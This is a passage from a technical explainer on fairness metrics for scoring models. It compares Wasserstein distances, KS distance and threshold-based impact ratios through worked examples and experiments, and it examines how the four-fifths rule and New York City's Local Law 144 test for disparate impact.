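Q_a(u) is the score at rank u, counted from the bottom, so Q_a(0.5) is group a's median. W₁ runs from 0 to 1 and is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In the example, the lowest 80% of group A are 0.1 away from their counterparts in group B and the top 20% are 0.4 away, so W₁ is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. When the score is a price, W₁ is an amount of money.

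Jiang and colleagues chose this distance partly because it remains informative when the groups have no scores in common. Groups typically share no exact values in samples of finely graded scores, and total variation computed directly from such a sample is then 1, however close the scores are.

W₂ and W∞ give large differences more weight than W₁ does. W₂ is the root-mean-square difference between paired scores, and W∞ is the largest difference at any rank. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the user set a tolerance on any of the three. In the example, W₂ is 0.20 and W∞ is 0.40. The one person who scores 0.9 accounts for half of W₁, four fifths of the squared differences in W₂, and all of W∞. Charpentier and colleagues give this sensitivity to outliers as one reason to prefer constraints on CDFs. It is a worse problem for prices than for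 probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

With more than two groups, the auditor also has to combine the distances between pairs. Suppose two groups have identical distributions and a third is 0.12 away from both. Han and colleagues average over pairs, which gives 0.08, while Wang and colleagues limit the largest distance, 0.12. Jiang and colleagues' measure, *strong pairwise demographic disparity*, adds up the distances and counts each pair in both directions, which gives 0.48. This sum grows with the number of groups, so auditors can't compare it between audits that use different numbers of groups.

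### Why the distance is an average over thresholds

Han and colleagues' second measure is the area between the CDFs, or ABCC:

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| dt

The gap in selection rates, integrated over all thresholds, equals W₁. Moving group A's scores until their distribution matches group B's changes group A's selection rate at any threshold t by |r_a(t) − r_b(t)|, so at least that share of the group must cross t. Pairing people by rank achieves this minimum at every threshold because it keeps everyone in order, so nobody moves up across t while someone else moves down across it.

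Now count the crossings in two ways. A person who moves from 0.4 to 0.5 crosses the thresholds in between, which make up 0.1 of the scale. Adding up over people therefore gives the average distance moved, W₁. Adding up over thresholds gives the area between the CDFs. Both totals count the same crossings, so

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| dt = ∫₀¹ |r_a(t) − r_b(t)| dt

The last expression is the absolute selection-rate gap, averaged over thresholds drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In the example, the gap is 80 percentage points for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, 20 points between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, as before. Jiang and colleagues proved this identity in 2019. They also interpreted W₁ as the share of one group's decisions that would change, at a random threshold, if its scores moved to match the other group's.

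The mean gap also averages the selection-rate gaps over all thresholds, but it keeps their signs and takes the absolute value only at the end. A person with a score of 0.7 passes 70% of all thresholds, so a group's mean score is its average selection rate. In the example, group B's advantage at low thresholds (0.08) cancels group A's at high ones (0.08). If one group's selection rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, nothing cancels and the mean gap equals W₁.

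Since an average can't exceed the largest value, the measures fall in a fixed order:

mean gap ≤ W₁ ≤ KS distance ≤ total variation

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a related bound. For scores from 0 to 1, it implies that the square of W₂ is at most twice the KS distance. So a small KS distance guarantees small Wasserstein distances, but not the reverse. For the groups that score 0.50 and 0.51, W₁ is 0.01 and the KS distance is 1.

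The identity also shows that W₁ counts thresholds nobody uses, which is its main weakness as a measure of decisions. If a fraud team investigates only claims scored above 0.9, 90% of the thresholds in the average are below its cut-off. A W₁ of 0.02 could mean a 2-point gap at every threshold, or a 20-point gap at every threshold above 0.9 and none below. De Vos and colleagues call ABPC and ABCC too rigid for this reason.

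### Rescaling scores and weighting thresholds

Suppose the firm squares every score. Nobody's rank changes, and if the firm also squares its cut-off, it will select the same people. The KS distance stays the same too, because every new threshold corresponds to an old one with the same selection rates. But squaring shrinks the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 and stretches the one from 0.5 to 0.9, so W₁ changes.

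A change of scale can alter the measured gap even when no one intends to deceive. Becker and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, where a firm can report either the probability or the weighted sum behind it. Both rank people in the same order, but their Wasserstein distances differ, even after each is divided by the length of its scale. A firm that wanted to hide a disparity could stretch the parts of the scale where the gap is small and compress the parts where it is large.

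Their remedy is to draw the thresholds from the population's own scores:

standardised gap = ∫₀¹ |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| f(t) dt

where f is the density of everyone's scores together. In other words, pick a person at random, select everyone who scores higher, note the gap, and average over all such picks. This is the same as replacing each score by its percentile in the whole population and then computing W₁, and rescaling doesn't change percentiles.

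| Measure | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 0.04 |
| KS distance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| W₁ (ABCC) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| W₂ | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Standardised gap | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Becker and colleagues give the range of the standardised gap as 0 to 1, but for demographic parity between two groups it can't exceed 0.5 unless some people have the same score. Even if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other, a cut-off at a randomly chosen person's score will, on average, split that person's group in half, with the other group entirely on one side. A standardised gap of 0.4 is therefore close to the worst case, which isn't necessarily true of a W₁ of 0.4.

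The weighting can change which disparity looks worse. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared men and women separately among high earners and among everyone else, as equalized odds requires. With uniform thresholds, the average gap was larger among high earners (0.161 against 0.118), but after standardising it was larger among the rest (0.164 against 0.107). Most people in these data have low scores, so standardising gives low thresholds more weight.

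They also recommend reporting how much of the average favours each group. On a data set of 1,000 German borrowers, removing sex from the model cut the standardised gap among good borrowers from 0.083 to 0.048. The first gap was almost entirely to women's disadvantage, while 93% of the second was in their favour. The total alone would look like a simple improvement. (The second gap is small enough to be chance, so this isn't good evidence that the model now favours women.)

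Standardising doesn't solve the problem of unused thresholds. If a system selects 2% of people, only 2% of the weight falls on thresholds at or above its cut-off. An auditor who knows something about the likely thresholds can choose the weights directly:

weighted gap = ∫₀¹ |r_a(t) − r_b(t)| w(t) dt

The weights w(t) add up to 1. Equal weights give W₁, weights that follow the population's scores give the standardised gap, and all the weight on one threshold gives the ordinary selection-rate gap. If a lender used a cut-off of 0.80 for nine months and 0.85 for three, the auditor could weight them 75% and 25%. If the gaps at those cut-offs were 4 and 8 points, the weighted gap would be 5 points.

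Rescaling the scores also weights the thresholds, but less visibly. Squaring the scores changes W₁ exactly as giving each threshold t a weight of 2t would, so high thresholds count more. Every W₁ therefore involves a choice of weights, even if the person who designed the scale never thought about it.

De Vos and colleagues turn ABCC into a regional measure by integrating only from a chosen score τ upwards. This weights all thresholds above τ equally and ignores the rest. They don't divide by the length of the region, so the result can't exceed 1 − τ. With τ at 0.7, a constant gap of 10 percentage points gives 0.03, and a reader has to divide by 0.3 to recover the average gap. Unlike the tail gap, this measure can stay small when the gap is large at only a few thresholds.

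### The census income experiment

Han and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters for models meant to be fair. They trained a plain neural network, a second one with a penalty on the mean gap, and a third by adversarial debiasing, in which another network tries to guess a person's group from the score and the model learns to prevent it. They trained each model ten times. The averages for men and women in the Adult data were:

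| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Selection-rate gap | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.5% | 25.9 points | 21.8 points | 0.99 |
| Mean-gap penalty | 85.0% | 1.3 points | 15.6 points | 0.81 |
| Adversarial | 76.3% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.88 |

The penalty removed 95% of the mean gap but only 18% of the area between the densities. It targeted the mean gap, so the fall in that gap is little evidence about the rest of the distribution. Judged by the mean gap alone, the model would look almost fair, for a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy.

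The adversarial model may have closed the selection-rate gap by selecting hardly anyone. According to De Vos and colleagues, about 24% of people in the Adult data have the higher income, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. The adversarial model is barely more accurate than that. Its ABPC also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

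The measures disagreed much less on ACS-Income, a newer census data set with about 1.66 million records. The penalty reduced both the mean gap and ABCC between men and women from 8.0 to 1.6 points. Han and colleagues show one model for these data whose mean and selection-rate gaps were both close to zero while the distributions clearly differed, but the table of averages suggests this wasn't typical. On a related task, predicting who has a job, the penalty removed 94% of the mean gap but only 54% of ABCC. How misleading the mean gap is seems to depend heavily on the data.

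There is reason for some caution about the ABPC figures. The true area between two densities is at least twice the selection-rate gap at any threshold. For the plain model on ACS-Income, the selection-rate gap between men and women was 9.1 points, so ABPC should be at least 0.18, but the reported value is 0.15. Smoothing probably caused the discrepancy. ABCC is the safer measure because it doesn't need smoothing.

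### Measures in recent use

The criticism in its present form comes from Han and colleagues' paper, although Jiang and colleagues made much of the same criticism in 2019. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often compare whole distributions, but they use different measures. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes ABCC among its metrics, while *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) reports the KS distance.

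Wasserstein distances are popular for training models as well as for evaluating them. *findr* (2026), a method for credit-risk scoring, adds W₁ to the training objective. Computing W₁ only requires sorting the scores, and it changes smoothly enough for the usual training algorithms to reduce it. A selection-rate gap is harder to reduce this way because it doesn't change until someone's score crosses the threshold.

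*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the test provides no evidence of a difference, though a weak classifier might miss one.

*RECAST* (2026) also uses W₁ but calls it "threshold-invariant demographic parity disparity". It equals ABCC when scores run from 0 to 1. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), a method for models built from decision trees, uses the square of W₂ instead. In the eleven-person example, that would be 0.04, a quarter of W₁.

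## How the two measurements come to disagree

The mean gap, W₁ and the KS distance compare whole distributions of scores, while the selection-rate gap and the impact ratio compare selection rates at one cut-off. Three invented examples, all with scores from 0 to 100, show how far the two kinds of measurement can disagree.

### An exam with equal averages

Two groups sit an exam. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 8 in group A and 12 in group B. Candidates who score above 40 pass, and those who score above 70 win a scholarship.

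The mean gap is zero and the KS distance is only about 0.10, yet 4.8% of group B win a scholarship, compared with 0.6% of group A (an impact ratio of 0.13). The scholarship cutoff of 70 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in group A but only 1.67 in group B, and the share of a normal distribution above a point falls very quickly as that point moves further above the mean. The advantage reverses at the pass mark, where 89% of group A pass, compared with 80% of group B.

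Some researchers compare groups by the AUC, which here is the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues, 2021) treats an AUC of 0.5 as complete fairness at every threshold. The exam is a counterexample, because both distributions are symmetrical around 50, which makes the AUC exactly 0.5, yet group B wins scholarships nearly eight times as often. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) had already criticised constraints based on the AUC and proposed constraints at a few points that matter for the decision.

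### A job test with slightly different averages

An employer's test has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, with a mean of 50 in group A and 47 in group B. The results depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 points | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 points | 0.76 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.2 points | 0.61 |
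| 70 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 points | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.09 points | 0.36 |

An employer that raised its cut-off from 50 to 70 could truthfully report that it had cut the gap between the groups by 90%. But members of group B, who had been three quarters as likely as members of group A to get an interview, would now be less than half as likely.

The gap shrinks above 50 because hardly anyone is left to select. The ratio falls because the number of people at each score drops faster in group B than in group A. If the groups are the same size, there are about 96 members of group B for every 100 of group A at a score of 50, but only 52 at a score of 70 and 39 at a score of 80. Each ten-point increase in score multiplies this figure by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. A difference in means that looks trivial in the middle of the scale can therefore produce a severe disparity when an employer is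 very selective.

### Fraud scores that differ only below the cut-off

A fraud team investigates claims that score above 70. In each group, 10% of claims score above 70, and the distribution of those scores is the same in both groups. The other 90% have scores spread evenly between 40 and 70 in group A, and between 10 and 40 in group B.

The KS distance is 0.9, because a cut-off of 40 would select all of group A and a tenth of group B. But the two groups have equal selection rates at 70 and every higher cut-off. These scores satisfy Le Nhat and colleagues' condition, demographic parity tails, with c = 70 and p = 0.9.

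The team can raise its cut-off without creating a gap in investigation rates, but lowering it would create one. Each point below 70 adds 3 percentage points to group A's rate and nothing to group B's, so at a cut-off of 60 the team would investigate 40% of group A and 10% of group B.

Developers can also create this pattern on purpose. Le Nhat and colleagues propose a correction that gives every group the same distribution of scores above a chosen boundary. Below it, people keep their original scores unless those scores would put them over the boundary. A large KS distance after such a correction therefore doesn't indicate an error.

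### What one measure guarantees about another

| Example | Mean gap | KS distance | AUC | Gap at 70 | Impact ratio at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.2 points | 0.13 |
| Job test | 3 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.2 points | 0.47 |
| Fraud scores | 27 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |

The fraud scores are the worst by KS distance and the exam is the best, but ranking by impact ratio at 70 exactly reverses the order.

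The KS distance does provide one firm guarantee: if it is D, no threshold has a gap above D. The guarantee for the impact ratio is much weaker. One minus the ratio equals the gap divided by the higher selection rate, r, so

impact ratio ≥ 1 − D/r

Suppose D is 0.02. If the higher selection rate is 50%, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is at least 0.96. That minimum falls to 0.80 when the higher rate is 10%, and to 0.50 when it is 4%. At 2% it is zero, so the system might select nobody from the other group. To guarantee a ratio of 0.8 when the higher rate is 2%, D must be no more than 0.004. An auditor who relied on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would need more than 460,000 people in each group to establish that, even if the observed distributions matched exactly. Counting the people selected at the actual cut-off requires far less data.

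Equal selection rates at one threshold also limit the gap in selection rates at other thresholds, but the limit is usually weak. Suppose two groups have the same selection rate r at some threshold. At higher thresholds, the gap can't exceed r. At lower thresholds, both rates lie between r and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − r. The fraud scores reach this second limit, with r at 10% and a gap of 90 percentage points.

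Parity at several thresholds limits how far apart the groups' score distributions can be. Between two thresholds where the groups' CDFs agree, the gap between the CDFs can't exceed the share of people who score between those thresholds. In their experiments, Charpentier and colleagues fixed the shares at 25%, 50% and 75%, which limits the KS distance to 0.25. Adding more thresholds lowered the KS distance further in their artificial data but made prediction errors larger. Parity at the quartiles is still not enough for a scholarship committee that selects 2% of candidates, since all the winners could come from one group.

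Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, prove a bound based on densities. If two groups' density curves on a scale from 0 to 1 never differ by more than ε, then

gap at t ≤ ε × min(t, 1 − t)

The bound is correct but loose. When the exam scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the densities differ by up to 1.66, so the bound on the gap at a threshold of 0.7 is about 50 percentage points. The true gap is 4.2 points, and the KS distance alone limits it to 10 points.

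The mean gap gives the weakest guarantee. Han and colleagues prove that if the selection-rate gap varies continuously with the threshold, it equals the mean gap at one threshold or more. Someone who wants the two measurements to agree can then find a threshold where they do (50 in the exam), but the theorem doesn't help anyone whose threshold is already fixed.

Imposing parity on the scores during training doesn't guarantee parity in the decisions. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) gives an example with a small data set, using a substitute measure that replaces each yes-or-no decision with a function of the score that is easier to optimise. The substitute measure shows no difference between the groups, but their actual selection rates differ by 25 percentage points.

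### Different base rates

Suppose from here on that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in a group who score 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Each group's mean score then equals its base rate, so the gap in mean scores equals the gap in base rates. Base rates of 50% and 47% would produce the difference in means from the job test.

How this affects selection depends on where the bar is. Chen, Shahverdi and colleagues (2020) imagine a college in *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)* where 20% of the women who apply have both a grade average of at least 3.5 and a test score of at least 1500, but only 10% of the men do. If the college admits everyone above this bar, its impact ratio is 0.5. The ratio at a lower bar could be much closer to 1, and the average grades and test scores of each group would not reveal the difference at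 the top.

### Features that predict one group less well

Groups with the same base rate can still have very different selection rates. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, and an employer scores each applicant from a reference. In group A, the references split applicants into two halves, one 80% qualified and the other 20%. In group B, the references are less informative, and the halves are 60% and 40% qualified.

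A calibrated score is 0.8 or 0.2 for members of group A, and 0.6 or 0.4 for members of group B. The mean is 0.5 in both groups. With a cut-off of 0.7 the employer selects half of group A and nobody from group B. With a cut-off of 0.5 it selects half of each group, and with a cut-off of 0.3 it selects half of group A and all of group B.

This is a general property of calibrated scores. Take one group with base rate p, and let Y be 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else. Among people with score s, the average of Y is s. It follows that

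mean of S = mean of Y = p

mean of S × Y = mean of S²

The covariance of S and Y is the mean of S × Y minus the product of their means, which gives

covariance of S and Y = mean of S² − p² = variance of S

The correlation ρ between score and outcome is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. One standard deviation of S cancels, leaving the standard deviation of S divided by that of Y. Since Y is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and therefore

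standard deviation of S = ρ × √(p(1 − p))

If the features contain no information about the outcome, ρ is 0 and everyone in the group gets the same score, p. If they predict it perfectly, ρ is 1 and every score is 0 or 1. The weaker the prediction, the closer a group's scores are to its average. The references have a correlation with the outcome of 0.6 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so the scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1.

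The same formula applies to the exam. If its scores were calibrated percentages and both groups had a base rate of 50%, standard deviations of 8 and 12 points would correspond to correlations of 0.16 and 0.24 between score and outcome. The scores would predict the outcome poorly in both groups, but the difference between the correlations is enough to produce an impact ratio of 0.13 at a cut-off of 70.

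When the two distributions have similar shapes, a cut-off above the shared base rate selects fewer people from the less predictable group, and a cut-off below it selects more. A lender with a strict cut-off will approve fewer people from a group whose members mostly have short credit histories, even if they repay just as often. In fraud detection, the less predictable group is investigated less often. Adding a feature that is informative about only one group can change that group's selection rate even if its members behave the same as before.

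De Vos and colleagues attribute unequal scores to biased historical data or to different base rates. Without either, they argue, a model trained only for accuracy will naturally produce fair scores. The example with references contradicts this. The labels are correct, the base rates are equal and the scores are as accurate as the references allow, but at a cut-off of 0.7 one group gets nothing. (The derivation does need calibration within each group. A model that is overconfident about the less predictable group could give it widely spread scores as well.)

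### Biased labels

A model trained on past decisions, such as recruiters' job offers, can inherit their biases. Chen and colleagues give the example of New York police officers' decisions about whom to frisk. A label can also be a proxy, as when a health programme predicts the cost of care instead of the need for it.

Errors of this kind can lower scores most at the top of the scale. Suppose a lender's records wrongly mark a random one in five of group B's repaid loans as defaults, while group A's records are correct. If the features identify the group well, the model will score each member of group B at 0.8 times their true repayment probability. Someone with a true probability of 0.30 gets 0.24, a loss of 6 points, while someone certain to repay gets 0.80, a loss of 20. A lender that approves only applicants above 0.86 would then reject every member of group B, even though the scores would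 appear calibrated when checked against the same records.

An auditor can't distinguish label errors from a real difference in base rates using the scores alone, since both lower group B's recorded repayment rate. The auditor also needs evidence about how the labels were produced, or a second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the errors.

De Vos and colleagues simulated biased labels with data on 7,032 telephone customers. The task was to predict which customers would leave, so that the company could offer them an incentive to stay. In one group, the researchers changed some customers' labels from "stayed" to "left". At three levels of bias, the share labelled as leaving was about 45%, 63% and 82% in that group, compared with 26% in the other. As the bias rose, a model with no fairness penalty produced larger differences between the groups, both over the whole scale and above the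 cut-off.

They also report that lowering the cut-off increased the measured unfairness. Their measure is the area between the CDFs above the cut-off, and for a given model, lowering the cut-off can never make that area smaller. The increase therefore doesn't show that the average gap above the cut-off grew.

### Mixtures of subgroups

A group can also have widely spread scores because it contains subgroups with different averages. Suppose group A's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, as in the exam. Group B consists of two equal-sized subgroups with means of 41 and 59, each with a standard deviation of 8. Group B's overall mean is then 50 and its standard deviation is about 12, also as in the exam.

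With a cutoff of 70, the selection rate is 0.6% for group A and 4.2% for group B. Within group B, the rate is 8.5% for the higher-scoring half and 0.01% for the other half. An auditor who compared only the two main groups would identify group A as the disadvantaged one and overlook the lower-scoring half of group B, who have the lowest chance of selection.

Weak prediction in group A and a mix of subgroups in group B can produce nearly the same difference in spread between the two groups' scores. If group A's scores are narrow because the features predict its outcomes poorly, better features may help. If group B's scores are wide because its subgroups score differently, the auditor should split the group and measure again.

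### Experiments that moved the threshold

A few studies have moved the threshold to test how often trained models show such disagreements. Chen and Wu used records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained models to predict reoffending within two years from a defendant's age, sex, number of earlier offences and type of charge, then compared selection rates for Black and White defendants at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. One model had no fairness constraint, one used an earlier method meant to give parity at the default threshold, and six used Chen and Wu's own methods, which bring the groups' whole score distributions closer together.

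| Models | Accuracy | Gap at the default threshold | Largest minus smallest gap, 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.4% | 22.5 points | 14.5 points |
| Earlier method | 57.4% | 6.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Whole distribution (six models) | 56.2–58.4% | 3.5–7.5 points | 5.7–9.8 points |

Both kinds of constraint made the gap smaller and steadier. Compared with the earlier method, the gap had a wider range in four of the six whole-distribution models, but its standard deviation was the same or slightly lower in all six. These results are only weak evidence that parity across thresholds requires matching the whole distribution. The constrained models were also not much more accurate than a coin toss. Their scores may therefore bunch around the average, leaving few people below 0.3 or above 0.7, which alone would keep the gap there small.

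Chen and Wu's methods had a clearer advantage for equalized odds. With them, the measured gap varied by between 4.0 and 10.9 points, compared with 12.3 points with no constraint and 15.4 points with an earlier equalized-odds method.

Pereira Barata and colleagues tested whether the AUC between groups tracks the selection-rate gap. They trained forests of decision trees with eleven different weights on fairness, for five combinations of data set and protected attribute, and measured the gap at nine cut-offs that selected between 10% and 90% of people. As the weight changed, the AUC and the gap moved together, with a correlation between 0.84 and 0.998 in 44 of the 45 combinations of data and cut-off.

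The exception was race in the Adult census data when the model selected only the top 10%, where the correlation was 0.27. Pereira Barata and colleagues set this aside because the gap there was negligible. However, when only 10% are selected, a small gap between groups' selection rates can still mean a noticeable ratio between them, and many systems act at selective cut-offs. The high correlations also show that both measures fell as the penalty grew, but not that the remaining gap was small or that the AUC would reveal a difference in spread like the one in the exam.

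Later experiments found clearer disagreements in models trained to close the mean gap. On a census data set about employment, Han and colleagues' penalised model had a mean gap of 0.4 points between men and women and a selection-rate gap of 1.0 point at a threshold of 0.5. The selection-rate gap averaged 3.3 points over all thresholds, so at some thresholds it must have been more than three times as large as at 0.5. In the Adult data, by contrast, the gap at 0.5 was large.

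De Vos and colleagues used their telephone data to compare a penalty on the whole distribution with a penalty on each group's top scorers, at cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. They judged both penalties by prediction quality and by parity above the cut-off. The two did about equally well at the lowest level of label bias, but with more bias the top-scorer penalty gave the better combination of quality and parity, and its advantage grew as the cut-off rose. They acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from the choice of measure, because the top-scorer penalty closely resembles the parity measure used to judge it.

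## Which threshold legal tests use

The best-known US legal test for unequal selection compares groups at the cut-off an employer uses. New York City's test for hiring tools that produce scores compares groups at the median score, regardless of the employer's cut-off. The same scores can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

### The four-fifths rule

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice that selects one group less often than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance.

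Congress added disparate-impact liability to Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion sharply critical of how agencies have applied the theory, sets out the three steps of a case. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

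The four-fifths rule concerns the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted jointly. The agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. The rule applies only at the cut-off in use and does not account for group differences elsewhere in the score distribution.

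A ratio below 0.8 doesn't make a practice illegal, because the employer can still justify it. The agencies may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.8, if the difference is both statistically and practically significant or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. They may disregard a ratio below 0.8 if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

When there are few applicants, the four-fifths rule often flags differences that are due to chance. Suppose 20 people from each of two groups apply, and every applicant has a 10% chance of selection. The impact ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 78% of the time, because selecting two people from one group and three from the other is enough. When there are many applicants, the rule can miss a real disparity. Selection rates of 50% and 41% give a ratio of 0.82, which passes, but with 10,000 applicants in each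 group the difference is 900 people, which can't plausibly be chance.

Under the Guidelines, a difference based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact if it isn't statistically significant, and the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

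Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking candidates by their scores, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. In the job test from the previous section, the impact ratio was 0.90 at a pass mark of 40 but 0.47 at 70. An employer who hires from the top of the ranking may in effect be using the higher pass mark.

Many employers select in several stages, and the Guidelines and the courts differ on which stage counts. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies will usually not examine a single stage if the whole process shows no adverse impact. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all White candidates.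 The Court held that this final result was no defence for the exam, so an early cut-off can create liability even if later stages reverse the gap.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

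If the tool makes a selection, the auditor compares selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. If it produces a score, the auditor compares *scoring rates*, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

scoring rate of group a = P(S > median of all scores | G = a)

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor treats the employer as if it selected the top half of applicants. This lets one audit pool data from several employers that use the same tool with different cut-offs. But few employers interview half of all applicants, and the ratio at the median is a poor guide to the ratio at higher cut-offs.

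Suppose two groups of equal size take a test, and their scores are normally distributed with means of 50 and 47.5 and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The median of all the scores is 48.75, and 55% of the first group and 45% of the second score above it. These scoring rates give an impact ratio of 0.82. If an employer interviews only people who score above 70, it selects 2.3% of the first group and 1.2% of the second, a ratio of 0.54.

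The published impact ratio can also show a disparity that doesn't exist at the employer's cut-off. In the fraud example in the previous section, the two groups had identical scores above 70 and very different ones below. If a hiring tool produced those scores for groups of equal size, the median would be about 43, with 90% of one group and 10% of the other above it. The published impact ratio would be 0.11, although an employer with a cut-off of 70 would interview both groups at the same rate.

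The city's first draft of the rules compared mean scores instead:

ratio of means = mean score of the group / highest mean score of any group

The ratio of mean scores was a worse measure because it depends on where the scale starts. Means of 50 and 47 give a ratio of 0.94. If the developer adds 400 points to everyone's score, the ratio becomes 0.99, although nobody's rank has changed. The revision fixed this problem by using the share of each group that scores above the median, which stays the same when everyone's score rises by the same amount.

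### Filippi and colleagues' critique

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither version can reliably detect bias, because neither accounts for the whole distribution. All of them worked for Holistic AI, a London company that audits AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in how the city defined an audit, but their examples are easy to check.

In the first, both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The ratio of means and the ratio at the median are both 1.0, however large the difference in spread. The scholarship exam in the previous section fits this pattern, so it would get a perfect result under either version of the rules.

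In the second example, the first group's scores cluster around 50, while half of the second group score around 20 and half around 80. Both metrics are again 1.0. With a high cut-off, the employer selects only people from the second group, and with a low one it rejects only people from that group.

In the third example, the lower halves of the two groups have the same score distribution, centred on 30. The upper halves are centred on 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. Both metrics are close to 1.0. If the scores in each upper half have a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 75 selects about 8% of the first group and 42% of the second.

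Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. Both use the impact ratio that results when an employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all candidates, for every p from 0 to 1. *AucDI* is the average of that ratio over all p. *PfDI* is the share of p values at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the exam, with groups of equal size, the narrower group has a PfDI of about 0.69, because its impact ratio is below 0.8 whenever the employer accepts fewer than about 31% of candidates.

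Both metrics allow weights on the values of p, so an auditor who knows that an employer selects between 5% and 10% of candidates can concentrate on that range. Filippi and colleagues weighted all values equally, so their metrics, like W₁, include many cut-offs the employer would never use.

They also had data on 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and selected those above 50. With two attributes, sex and ethnicity, there were 20 combinations to check. In 16 of them, the median and the company's real cut-off gave the same verdict for every group, using 0.8 as the limit. These are the other four:

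| Model and group | Ratio of means | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The test using the median missed three failures that occurred at the real cut-off and showed one that did not. The ratio of means was above 0.8 in all four cases. This evidence is fairly modest because the median and the real cut-off differ by only about 0.01 in model 1, and Filippi and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

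Filippi and colleagues' own metrics did not predict results at the real cut-off clearly better than the median ratio did. AucDI detected only one of the three failures the median ratio had missed. PfDI detected all three, but it also flagged model 2, whose ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91. Filippi and colleagues accept that testing the decisions directly is better when the cut-off is known, and they recommend whole-distribution metrics when it isn't. An audit under Local Law 144 could report both the ratio at the median and the ratio at each employer's cut-off.

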